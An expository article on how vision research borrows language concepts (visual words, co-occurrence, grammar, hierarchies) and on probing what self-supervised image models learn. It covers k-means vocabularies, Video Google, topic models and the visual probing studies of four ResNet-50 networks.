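# Visual words and compositional hierarchy as tests of what image models learn

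## How an image can be treated like a text

A visual word is a group of similar image pieces that researchers treat as one recurring unit, much as a word recurs across the sentences of a language. Computer vision engineers first used visual words to search and classify photographs. Other analogies with language followed, such as visual context, visual grammar, and hierarchies that build objects from parts or sort them into kinds. Researchers now also use these analogies to study whether a vision model trained only on pixels has learned units and relations like those of a language.

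Spaces divide a sentence into words, but a photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, with no such divisions. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) attribute the difficulty to the visual signal, which is continuous, high-dimensional and "not structured for human communication", whereas language is discrete. A word also recurs with the same spelling in thousands of sentences, but *Random Indexing for Image Change Detection*, a 2026 paper on comparing two images of one scene, notes that the same physical surface photographed on two dates will not in general produce identical numbers.

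*BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) trains a vision network in much the same way as BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. BERT chooses each missing word from a fixed list, but no such list exists for pieces of an image. *BEiT* therefore uses a trained tokenizer that supplies a list of 8,192 integer codes.

### The parts of the analogy

Each borrowed term carries a requirement from linguistics that its visual counterpart may or may not meet.

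| In a text | In an image | What the counterpart must do to earn the name |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The whole image | Contain several units whose combination matters |
| Word | A group of similar regions | Recur in many images and stand for roughly the same thing each time |
| Context | Neighbouring regions, or the rest of the image | Make some words likelier than others |
| Grammar | Rules of arrangement | Allow some arrangements of the same words and exclude others |
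| Taxonomy | Kinds of things | Place words under kinds, so that what holds of the kind holds of its members |

*Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing* (Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) makes the most literal comparison between images and text. It treats an image as a sentence, superpixels (irregular regions of neighbouring pixels that look alike) as words, and pixels as letters. Words must recur, but superpixels do not repeat from one image to the next, so the paper groups similar superpixels from many images and treats each group as a word. Nearly every method in this field uses a similar fix. The resulting visual words come from a clustering program, under settings that a researcher chose, rather than from speakers of a language, so structure found among them may come from the program.

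Methods labelled a "grammar" often do less than the word suggests. *From visual words to a visual grammar* (Foncubierta-Rodríguez, Müller and Depeursinge, 2017) adjusts the counts of visual words in an image for how informative, interchangeable and ambiguous each word is. None of these adjustments is a rule about which visual words may appear next to each other.

### From pixels to features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for grouping because a small shift or a change in lighting alters most of their values. Most methods therefore compare features, which are vectors that a network or a fixed formula computes from the pixels.

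The usual network today is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). The network multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted mix of the other patches' vectors to each patch's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Each patch's final vector is its patch feature. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compares three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models from Meta, with patch features of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

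By the last layer of a vision transformer, a patch's feature describes both the patch and its surroundings, so identical brown squares on a dog and on a sofa can have very different features. If a researcher clusters these features into visual words and finds that similar words occur in similar contexts, the finding may be partly circular, because the features already contain information about context. A vision transformer starts with almost no information about which patches are neighbours, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, and has to learn it, whereas convolutional networks, the older design, build locality into each layer.

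Self-supervised training sets the network's weights without human labels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes training on a "pretext task" defined on the raw images, such as restoring missing content or recognising that two altered views come from one picture. He and colleagues used the second kind, known as contrastive training. They took two random crops of one photograph and trained the network to give them features similar to each other and unlike those of other photographs. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead removed patches and trained the network to fill in the missing pixels. They had to remove about 75 per cent of each image, where BERT typically hides 15 per cent of a text, because images are so redundant that a network can restore a single missing patch by extending the colours and lines around it, with little grasp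 of objects.

Self-supervised training uses no labels, but images contain plenty of information about which patterns appear together. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes self-supervised learning as exploiting "the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images". We would therefore expect to find traces of these co-occurrences in the learned features.

### Patches, superpixels and keypoints

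The square grid patch is the simplest unit, but it ignores the picture's content, so one ear may fall across four squares. Superpixels follow visible edges better. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Basaj and colleagues ran it at 15, 50 and 80 segments per image to get regions of several sizes. Keypoints, also called interest points, are locations where a detector finds a distinctive change in brightness, such as at a corner. A method such as SIFT then describes the area around each keypoint with 128 numbers.

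The choice of patches limits the vocabulary before any grouping begins. A keypoint detector finds little in a clear sky, so few of the resulting words will represent sky, while a grid cuts the same sky into dozens of nearly identical patches.

### Grouping pieces into words with k-means

K-means is the standard way to turn features into a vocabulary. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and k starting centres. The algorithm assigns each feature to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its features, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes.

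We can run k-means with k = 2 on six points in two dimensions: A (1, 1), B (1, 4), C (4, 1), D (7, 7), E (7, 10) and F (10, 7). We start with a poor choice of centres, A and C. B is nearer to A, while D, E and F are nearer to C, so the first clusters are {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Their means are (1, 2.5) and (7, 6.25). C is now closer to the first centre (squared distance 11.25) than to the second (about 36.6), so it moves to the first cluster. The new means are (2, 2) and (8, 8). Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

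The two centres are now the vocabulary. A new point at (4, 4) has a squared distance of 8 from the first centre and 32 from the second, so it is assigned to word one. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. *CAPTOR* (2026), a method for linking caption terms to image regions, runs k-means over the patch features of a whole image collection and summarises each image by the fraction of its patches assigned to each word. This is a form of the "bag of visual words", which discards the positions of the patches.

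K-means returns clusters even when the data contain none. With k = 50, it divides points scattered evenly over a square into 50 clusters, and it assigns any new point to one of them, however unusual that point is. The existence of visual words is therefore not evidence of structure in the data, and any such evidence has to come from what the words can be used to do. The choice of k also matters because it sets the size of the vocabulary. Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues explain that a large vocabulary splits one meaning among several words (synonymy), a small one merges several meanings into a single word (polysemy), and no size has proved best for every task.

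### Context and co-occurrence

Linguists can study meaning without a dictionary by using the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. To apply it to images, a researcher chooses either the whole image or a region of it as the context, then counts which visual words appear together there. The counts below are invented. They assume a collection of 1,000 images, of which 200 contain the visual word "road" and 300 contain "grass".

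| Visual word | Images containing it | Also containing "road" | Also containing "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, side view | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Wheel, oblique view | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Hoof | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would give:

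$$PMI(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For the side view of a wheel and "road", the PMI is log(0.06 / (0.1 × 0.2)) = log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms, so the pair occurs three times as often as it would by chance. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative value would mean that the two words occur together less often than they would by chance. The oblique wheel has half the counts of the side view but the same PMI values in both columns, while the hoof has a different pattern, which suggests from the table alone that the two wheels belong together.

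PMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each appear in only one of the thousand images, and by chance it is the same image, their PMI is log 1,000, or about 6.9, based on a single co-occurrence.

Synonymy is also harder to carry over from text to images. Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues require synonyms to have similar patterns of association but seldom appear together, since a writer who has chosen one term rarely needs the other. Images may well break the second condition. If k-means has split grass into two clusters, a single lawn will often contain both.

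Embeddings compress such patterns into short vectors, one per word. In word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, a small network learns to predict either the words around a given word or the word from its surroundings. Words that share contexts end up with nearby vectors. GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, fits vectors directly to the co-occurrence table, so that the dot product of two word vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of the pair's count. Directions in these spaces can also carry meaning. For example, the offset from a country to its capital is roughly the same for different countries. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) looks for comparable geometry in vision models that process pictures of written words.

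### Grammar and the two kinds of hierarchy

Co-occurrence says little about arrangement, which is the business of grammar. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that expand each hidden symbol into a sequence of lower symbols, whatever surrounds it. Three rules are enough for an endless row of houses:

- Street → House Street
- Street → House
- House → door window

Applying the first rule once, then the second, then the third twice yields "door window door window". The rules can produce a row of any length, but never "door door window". In a long row, "window door" is almost as common a neighbouring pair as "door window", yet only "door window" forms a house. A model therefore needs more than counts of adjacent pairs to recover the hidden symbol House. Images lack the single reading order that strings have, so anyone who writes a grammar for images has to choose a substitute.

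The street grammar is a compositional hierarchy, in which small parts form larger ones. A taxonomy instead arranges things by kind, with spaniels under dogs and dogs under mammals. The best-known taxonomy of words is WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton University, which groups synonyms into sets and links each set to a more general one. WordNet also records that a wheel is part of a car, but it stores part-of links separately from kind-of links. The distinction matters because anything true of all dogs is also true of spaniels, but most of what is true of a car is not true of its wheel.

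Part-whole relations and relations between kinds look different in images. A wheel is in the same picture as its car, inside the car's outline. A spaniel and a terrier look alike but need not appear in the same picture. So tests based on co-occurrence tend to find parts and settings, while tests based on feature similarity tend to find kinds. Papers use "hierarchy" for both relations, including recent work with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a feature as a sum of a few recurring components. Basaj and colleagues call their scheme of images, words and pixels a "taxonomy", although it is a hierarchy of parts.

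### Probes and controls

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a network's features. The researcher freezes the network, computes features for many images, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property, such as whether the image contains a street, from those features. High accuracy on new images means that the features encode the property, even though nobody trained the network to report it.

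The classifier needs to be simple, because a large, flexible one might work out the property for itself from almost any detailed description of the image, and its success would then reveal little about how the network organises information. The usual choice is a linear classifier, which can only weigh and add the numbers it receives. Its score measures how accessible a property is, and information can be present without being accessible in this way. He and colleagues' masked-patch experiments illustrate the difference. When they deepened the part of the network that restores pixels during training and is then discarded, the linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 65.5 to 73.5 per cent. When they retrained the whole network on the labels, the same change raised accuracy only from 84.8 to 84.9 per cent.

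Probing also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance* raises this objection to visual probing and proposes removing the information about a concept from the features and measuring how performance changes.

Every score needs to be compared with what random units, shuffled images or an untrained network would produce. Random units, such as patches sorted into arbitrary groups, show whether the particular vocabulary matters. Shuffling keeps the data but destroys one relation in it. *CAPTOR*, for example, scores a caption term by comparing the images whose captions mention it with all the rest, then repeats the calculation on randomly chosen sets of the same size to see how high the score gets when captions carry no information. An untrained network with the same design and random weights is often the hardest comparison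 to beat, because neighbouring patches already share colour and texture. A random network preserves much of that similarity in its features, so k-means will find clusters in them.

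## Visual words from clustered image descriptors

The first visual words were computed with fixed formulas, without a neural network. They grew out of the study of texture, the fine repeated pattern that distinguishes plaster from ribbed paper. In 1981 the vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people perceive texture through elementary units, which he called textons. Malik, Belongie and colleagues (1999), in *Textons, Contours and Regions*, likened the texton to the phoneme, the unit of sound in speech, but noted that Julesz had given no working definition for grey-level images. They defined a texton as a combination of linear filter outputs that often occur together. A linear filter is a small grid of weights that a program applies around each pixel, multiplying the pixel values by the weights and adding the results. The output is large where the image contains a particular feature,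 such as a vertical edge of a certain width.

Thomas Leung and Jitendra Malik used this idea to recognise materials, in work published in full in 2001. They applied 48 filters for edges, bars and spots, clustered the pixels by the resulting 48 numbers, and used the cluster centres as textons. Because a rough surface looks different as the light changes, they also aligned 20 photographs of each material, taken under different lighting and viewpoints, and clustered the points by their combined 960 numbers. *Classifying Images of Materials* (Varma and Zisserman, 2002) reports that this method identified 95.6 per cent of materials from 20 new photographs, but only 87 per cent from a single one.

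Varma and Zisserman identified materials from a single photograph. They ran k-means separately on 20 materials, took 10 textons from each, and described every image by how often each of the 200 textons occurred in it. A new image received the label of the known image with the most similar counts. With their best set of filters, the label was correct for about 96 per cent of test images across 61 materials.

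They also compared a picture of ribbed paper, from the Columbia-Utrecht database of textures, with the same picture rotated 90 degrees. With Leung and Malik's filters, k-means produced two sets of textons, one essentially a rotated copy of the other. With filters that keep only the strongest response across all orientations, the two sets were virtually identical. The choice of filters therefore determined, before any clustering, whether upright and sideways ribs would be one word or two.

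### Video Google

Sivic and Zisserman's *Video Google* (2003) dealt with objects instead of materials. A user outlines an object in one frame of a film, and the program lists the other frames that show it. Text search engines are fast because they keep an index from each word to the documents that contain it. To build the same kind of index for a film, Sivic and Zisserman needed a visual equivalent of words.

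Their program first detects distinctive regions in each frame. One detector finds corner-like features, and another finds blobs that contrast with their surroundings, such as a dark window in a grey wall. A typical frame yields about 1,600 regions. The program then describes each region with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT divides the region into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, giving 128 numbers. Detectors often misplace a region by a few pixels, but such a shift hardly changes these numbers.

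SIFT computes descriptors with a fixed formula and has no weights to train. Clusters of SIFT descriptors can therefore reveal regularities in photographs that the formula captures, but not what a trained network has learned. To study that, researchers have to cluster the network's own features instead.

Sivic and Zisserman tracked each region through successive frames, discarded unstable regions, and averaged each remaining region's descriptors across its frames. They then used k-means to group about 200,000 averaged descriptors from the film *Run Lola Run* into about 6,000 words for corner-like regions and 10,000 for blobs. They chose the vocabulary sizes that gave the best search results on a set of test frames, so these sizes do not measure how many kinds of region the film contains.

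### Counting, weighting and comparing

Once every region has a word, an image can be represented as a list of how many times each word appears in it. The invented example below has four words and three images, with ten regions in each image. The words have English names for readability, but k-means outputs only cluster numbers.

| Image | corner | arc | leaf | brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle by a wall | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
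| Bicycle on a lawn | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Wall with ivy | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A common way to compare two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the proportions are the same and 0 when the images share no words. On the raw counts, the bicycle by a wall scores higher with the ivy-covered wall (0.88) than with the other bicycle (0.67), because it and the ivy-covered wall both contain many corners.

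Text search engines avoid this problem by giving less weight to common words. The standard weighting, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives word *i* in image *d* the value

$$t_i = \frac{n_{id}}{n_d} \log \frac{N}{n_i}$$

Here $n_{id}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the image, $n_d$ is the number of words in the image, $N$ is the number of images, and $n_i$ is, in the usual version, the number of images that contain the word. "Corner" occurs in all three images, so its weight is log(3/3) = 0. The other words each occur in two images, so their weight is log(3/2), about 0.41, and "arc" in the first image has the value 0.3 × 0.41, about 0.12. With these weights, the two bicycles score 0.90, and the first bicycle and the wall score 0.28.

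Tf-idf weighting helped less on real film. Sivic and Zisserman took 164 frames from 19 locations in *Run Lola Run* and used each frame to search for the others from the same location. They scored the rankings from 0 (all the right frames first) to 1, with 0.5 for a random order. Unweighted word frequencies scored 0.0153 and tf-idf scored 0.0132. The ranking was perfect for 17 of the 19 locations, but they had tuned the vocabulary on the same frames.

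For searches through whole films they made two additions. They removed the most frequent 5 per cent and the rarest 10 per cent of words, much as a text search engine ignores "the". They also checked whether matching regions had other matching regions nearby, which restores some of the arrangement that a bag of words throws away. (Some later neural networks classify images well without any such arrangement.)

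For a better test of the vocabulary, Sivic and Zisserman applied the words from *Run Lola Run* unchanged to a second film, *Groundhog Day*. In one search, the first 26 frames returned all contained the object. They did not claim that the vocabulary would suit all images, and suggested that cities and forests might need different ones. Each search was also for one particular object, such as a poster that reappears around Berlin. A cluster that matched the English word "wheel" would have to cover wheels of every make, which is much harder than matching one object.

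### Topic models

To get from particular objects to kinds of object, researchers borrowed topic models from text analysis. A topic model assumes that each document mixes a few hidden topics and that each topic has its own preferred words. For images, the version called probabilistic latent semantic analysis gives the probability of visual word *w* in image *I* as

$$P(w \mid I) = \sum_z P(w \mid z)\,P(z \mid I)$$

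where *z* runs over the topics. Suppose that one topic produces 40 per cent corners and 60 per cent arcs, and another 80 per cent corners and 20 per cent bricks. An equal mixture of the two gives 60 per cent corners, 30 per cent arcs and 10 per cent bricks, which are exactly the proportions in the first image of the table. We could call the topics "bicycle" and "wall".

The program must find both sets of probabilities from the counts alone. It estimates how likely each topic is to have produced each word in each image, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Fitting hundreds of images at once rules out most of the pairs of topics that would fit a single image. In 2005 Josef Sivic, Bryan Russell and colleagues fitted such a model to unlabelled photographs and found topics that matched categories such as faces and motorbikes.

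That result is evidence of structure above the single word, because the program had no labels showing which images contained faces. But the researcher chooses the number of topics, and each topic groups whatever tends to occur together, so a "car" topic may include a good deal of road.

### Trees of patches

*Nested Dictionary Learning for Hierarchical Organization of Imagery and Text* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) arranges topics in a tree, whereas ordinary topic models put them all on one level. The model gives each image a path from the root to a leaf and assigns each patch of the image to one node on that path. Because all paths share the root and many share the next few nodes, patches that occur in many kinds of image tend to end up near the top and specialised patches lower down.

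The model also replaces the fixed list of visual words with a learned dictionary of at most 400 components, or atoms. It treats each patch as a weighted sum of a few atoms, and each node has its own probability of using each atom. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a vocabulary size, which can affect accuracy. An earlier tree model that used ordinary visual words classified 77.4 per cent of test scenes correctly with 240 words but did much worse with 150 or 400.

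They fitted the model to 320 photographs in ten categories from MSRC, a Microsoft image database, using raw colour patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The tree started with four levels, and the fitting procedure, which could add or remove levels, extended it to a maximum depth of six. The second level separated images with grass, images with flowers, and urban scenes with cars and buildings. In one pair of images, one of a sheep and one of a cow, patches of grass and legs went to shared upper nodes, while patches with each animal's own colour and texture went to separate nodes below.

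The sheep and cow are only one example, and the model would push shared patches towards the root in almost any collection. A comparison with a similar model that has only one level gives stronger evidence. On the MSRC images, the tree's error in reconstructing patches was about 16 per cent lower. Li and colleagues also generated artificial data from a known tree and recovered that tree when they started with three to five paths, though less accurately from other starting points. They did not test data generated without a tree, which would have shown how much tree structure the method produces when the data have none.

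It is also unclear what relation the tree represents. Its levels order patches by how widely images share them, but they form neither a taxonomy nor a compositional hierarchy, since sheep are not a kind of grass and grass is not a part of a sheep. Bannour and Hudelot (2012), in *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hiérarchies*, make the related complaint that hierarchies built from visual information alone are hard to interpret at higher levels of abstraction.

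### Words or letters

The main objection to visual words is that many of them correspond to nothing we could name. *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches* (Singh, Gupta and Efros, 2012) cites an earlier finding that some visual words capture parts of objects but most encode "simple oriented bars and corners", and would be better called visual letters. Small regions on the edge of a bicycle wheel and the rim of a plate both contain little more than a curved line. K-means may well put both into one word, while splitting the wheel's spokes among several words by angle.

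Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues use topics to measure this ambiguity. For each topic, they rank all words by probability, so that a word more probable than nearly all the others scores close to 1. A word's ambiguity is its second-highest score across topics. A word whose two highest scores are 0.95 and 0.90 has an ambiguity of 0.90, and they multiply its count by 0.10. They also report that an earlier topic-based method discarded words with no strong tie to any topic, removing up to 92 per cent of a vocabulary with little effect on classification. This suggests that most words in such a vocabulary contribute little to telling images apart.

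### Mid-level discriminative patches

Singh and colleagues looked for better visual words using larger patches, at least 80 pixels square. They described the patches with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which, like SIFT, uses a fixed formula to record edge directions in a grid of cells. K-means often grouped patches that looked nothing alike, so they used it only to produce rough starting clusters.

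They then trained a linear classifier for each cluster to detect its patches, using patches from thousands of random Flickr photographs as negative examples. They ran each detector on a second, unseen set of images, and its five best matches became the new cluster. The two sets then swapped roles, and the process usually settled after four or five rounds. Without the swap, most detectors memorised their original patches, and bad clusters did not improve.

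To compare the results with visual words, they measured purity and coverage on 1,500 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with labelled objects. Purity is the percentage of a cluster's members that show the same thing, approximated using the object labels. Coverage is the number of images in which the cluster appears. They report that their clusters had substantially higher purity than visual words, with little loss of coverage. Larger patches and a new descriptor can't explain the whole gain, because the new clusters also beat plain k-means on the same HOG descriptors.

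Object labels are a crude measure of purity, since a bus wheel and a car wheel look alike but carry different labels. Singh and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the ten strongest matches for each of the 30 best clusters, and on average 73 per cent were visually consistent with their cluster. That figure covers only the best of a few thousand clusters, and the paper gives no human score for visual words to compare it with. In a more direct comparison on classification, with 1,000 units each and the same kind of classifier, visual words reached an average precision of 0.54 and the new patches 0.65.

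Even these cleaner units only partly match the words of a language. Some clusters contain horses' legs or whole plates, but others contain the front corner of a train, for which English has no everyday word. English also has words, such as "wall", for things that are usually too plain for a detector to pick out.

Singh and colleagues also looked for pairs of patches that keep the same relative position from image to image. Such pairs can resolve ambiguity, as context does in a sentence. One cluster mixed two different things, but a single meaning remained when the researchers kept only the matches in the right place relative to a motorcycle wheel. The pairs added little to classification, where using the 250 best as extra words raised average precision from 0.65 to 0.66.

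## Visual probing: language tests applied to four self-supervised models

The visual words described so far helped programs search and classify photographs. In 2021 Basaj and colleagues used them to examine four frozen self-supervised networks. They trained probes on the networks to tell which visual words an image contains, how many it contains, and whether someone has swapped one for another. Alexis Conneau and colleagues had run similar tests on sentences in 2018, checking whether the vector that a network computes for a sentence reveals how long the sentence is, whether it contains a particular word, or whether a noun or verb has been replaced.

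*Visual Probing* (2021), published in IEEE Access in 2023, extends the same group's earlier study. It uses a different vocabulary, and some of its findings contradict those of the first study. Both papers call their list of unit types a "taxonomy", but neither tests whether a network treats spaniels as a kind of dog.

### The four networks

All four networks share one design, ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and all four learned from the ImageNet photographs. Each turns an image into 2,048 numbers at its second-to-last layer, and the probes read those numbers. The networks differ in how they learned:

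- MoCo v1 is the contrastive method of He and colleagues. It contrasts each crop with a stored queue of features from earlier images.
- SimCLR v2 is also contrastive, but takes its comparison images from a single large batch of up to 4,096. During training it passes the features through a small extra network, called a projection head, before comparing them.
- BYOL does without comparison images. One copy of the network learns to match the features that a second copy computes for another view of the same picture.
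- SwAV groups features into clusters as it trains, and learns to predict the cluster of one view from another view.

Basaj and colleagues downloaded public versions of these networks, which differ in their training settings as well as their methods. A gap between two scores may therefore come from the settings rather than the method.

### Building the vocabulary

The researchers took their visual words from a fifth network to avoid favouring any of the four. This network, GoogLeNet, was trained on human labels to classify ImageNet photographs. They used ACE, a procedure introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) to list the image parts that lead a classifier to a particular class.

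ACE starts with photographs of one class, such as bicycles. It runs SLIC on each photograph three times, with settings of 15, 50 and 80 segments. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the average segment holds about 3,345 pixels in the coarsest run and 627 in the finest, so a whole wheel and a few of its spokes can both become units. ACE then passes each segment through GoogLeNet separately and records the output of an intermediate layer, mixed4c. It groups these outputs within the class using k-means, so one bicycle cluster might hold spokes and another handlebars.

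The number of clusters per class is adjustable. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive program built on ACE, uses the same three segment counts and the same layer but makes 10 clusters per class by default. A later paper from the visual probing group used 25.

### Ranking the clusters with TCAV

Many clusters are of little use to the classifier, so ACE ranks them with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To score the spokes cluster, a linear classifier first learns to separate mixed4c outputs for spokes from outputs for random images. The direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary becomes the vector *v* for spokes. For each bicycle photograph *x*, the program then calculates how the network's bicycle score would change if the layer's output *g(x)* moved slightly in that direction:

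$$S(x) = \nabla h(g(x)) \cdot v$$

Here *h* is the part of the network that turns the layer's output into a score for "bicycle". The TCAV score is the fraction of bicycle photographs for which *S* is positive. In an invented example where the layer's output is two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a *v* of (0.6, 0.8) give *S* = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so slightly more "spokes" would raise the bicycle score. If *S* is positive for 45 photographs out of 50, the TCAV score is 0.9. The method of finding *v* seems to matter little, because *FastCAV* (2025) uses a faster calculation and reports similar explanations from both TCAV and ACE.

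The two studies built vocabularies from the ranked clusters in different ways. Basaj and colleagues worked with 55 ImageNet classes from five groups (animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruits). They kept the 100 clusters with the highest TCAV scores, with at least one for every class. The extended study began with about 18,000 clusters, discarded those with the lowest TCAV scores until 6,000 remained, and ran k-means again to merge these into 50 words.

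On average, each of the 50 words merges 120 clusters from different classes, so one word can cover grass under cows and grass under tractors. The 100 words of the first study correspond much more closely to parts of particular kinds of object. In both studies, TCAV favours pieces that indicate a class label, because it was designed to find them.

To find the words in a new image, the program cuts the image into superpixels, passes each through GoogLeNet, and assigns it to the nearest word.

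### The five tasks

An invented photograph can illustrate the tasks. It shows a bicycle leaning against a brick wall above a strip of grass, and its superpixels fall into 18 of the first study's 100 visual words, including three that we could call "spokes", "brick" and "grass".

**Word Content** tests which words are present. The input is the network's 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph, and the labels are 100 yes-or-no answers, one per word. For this photograph, 18 are yes and 82 are no. A separate logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, predicts each answer.

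**Sentence Length** has the same input, but the label is the number of different words, here 18. Unlike in a written sentence, repeats do not count, so forty pieces of brick add only one to the total. The researchers divided the possible counts into five equal ranges, and the classifier has to choose the right range. The simple images that Basaj and colleagues show contain fewer than 13 different words, and the complex ones more than 42.

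**Character Bin** takes a single superpixel as input, such as the front wheel alone on a grey background. The label is one of six size ranges, measured in non-grey pixels. The task imitates a test of how many letters a word has.

**Semantic Odd Man Out** tests whether the network's features show that a piece of an image does not belong. The program replaces one superpixel with a similarly shaped one from another image and a different visual word, such as a patch of tiger fur in the middle of the brick wall. The probe then uses the network's features for the whole image to predict whether it was altered. The extended study has a close version, in which the new word is similar to the old one, as stone is to brick, and a far version, in which it is less similar, as fur is.

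**Mutual Word Content**, which the extended study adds, concerns relations between visual words, such as "spokes" and "brick" in the bicycle photograph. The researchers summarise these relations with an attraction coefficient, but the paper's definition of it conflicts with the table of results. The definition makes the coefficient a slope that falls when a word attracts, while the table treats positive values as attraction. A word with a coefficient of 0.3 would attract more than a word with −0.3 according to the table, but less according to the definition. Until someone checks the calculation, readers can't tell from the table which words attract.

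### What the first study found

Both studies score the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no label, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two images with spokes score 0.9 and 0.4, while three without spokes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. When a word is rare, a classifier can get high accuracy by always answering "no", but it can't get a high AUC that way. For Sentence Length and Character Bin, the researchers scored each range against all the others and combined the results.

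Basaj and colleagues reported these AUC scores, alongside each network's accuracy when a linear classifier sorts the ImageNet test images into classes:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Word Content | Sentence Length | Character Bin | Odd Man Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.559 |
| SimCLR v2 | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.625 |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 0.795 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
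| SwAV | 75.3% | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.530 |

They concluded that the networks encode strong semantic knowledge, meaning information about which visual words are present, but that this knowledge does not correspond to classification accuracy. SwAV has the highest classification accuracy but the lowest Word Content score. This is a little surprising because SwAV is the only one of the four methods that trains by clustering, although it clusters whole views of images, whereas the visual words are clusters of image pieces.

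The models score highest on Character Bin, the least demanding task. Each superpixel is shown on a grey background, so a larger one leaves less of the picture grey, and almost any network that responds to colour will preserve that difference. Basaj and colleagues read the scores as a sign that the features encode a superpixel's approximate shape, though they acknowledge that the label is only a count of pixels.

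Sentence Length is harder to dismiss, but busy photographs also have more edges and colours, and a probe could use those without any information about visual words. The networks also differ by image complexity, which the overall scores don't show. SwAV has the lowest overall score on this task but does well on simple images, while BYOL does worse on simple images than on complex ones.

### Where the extended study disagrees

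The extended study ran the tests on the same four methods, and three of the results changed.

| | First study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 100 words from 55 classes | 50 words merged from 6,000 clusters |
| Superpixel replaced in Odd Man Out | Chosen at random | Chosen with a bias towards the centre |
| Odd Man Out AUC | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Correlation of Word Content with accuracy | −0.37 | 0.72 |
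| Words that the features encode best | Patterned textures | Lines and forms |

The Odd Man Out scores changed most. Basaj and colleagues had concluded that self-supervised networks "struggle to retain information about semantic consistency" and warned that this might pose a risk. The extended study's scores of 0.82 to 0.88 make that conclusion hard to maintain.

The most likely reason for the difference is the position of the replacements. One of 80 segments covers about 1.25 per cent of an image. Replacing a segment in a corner may change only a bit of sky, and ResNet-50 dilutes the change further by averaging its final features over a 7 × 7 grid of positions. ImageNet photographs usually show their subject near the middle, so a central replacement tends to damage the subject. Training also tends to make the networks less sensitive to corners, because it rewards them for giving similar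 features to different crops of a photograph, and a detail in one corner often appears in only one of the crops. But the vocabulary also changed between the studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

Basaj and colleagues had also suggested that the networks differ because some have a projection head, which they argued lets a network retain information about changes to its input. They listed SimCLR v2 and BYOL as having one and SwAV and MoCo v1 as lacking one, which matches the order of the scores in the first study. However, the extended study lists SwAV as having a projection head, which puts the lowest-scoring network in the same group as the two highest-scoring ones.

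The relation between probing scores and accuracy is even less secure. The correlation of −0.37 in the first study (calculated from the table above) depends on one network, SwAV, and becomes 0.84 without it. In the extended study, the correlation is 0.72 for Word Content and 0.96 for Mutual Word Content. With only four networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so most of these values are compatible with both no relation and a strong one. The 0.96 barely passes, and one such result can easily arise by chance when there are several tasks to choose from. Four networks are too few to show whether a network's stock of visual words is related to its accuracy.

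### Textures, lines and forms

A probe detects some visual words more easily than others, and the researchers asked people what the easy ones had in common. In the first study, people described the five best-detected words as having distinct, non-uniform textures and the five worst-detected as more uniform. Basaj and colleagues suggested that self-supervised features favour patterns. MoCo v1 did better than the other three networks on non-uniform textures, while those three were above average on uniform ones.

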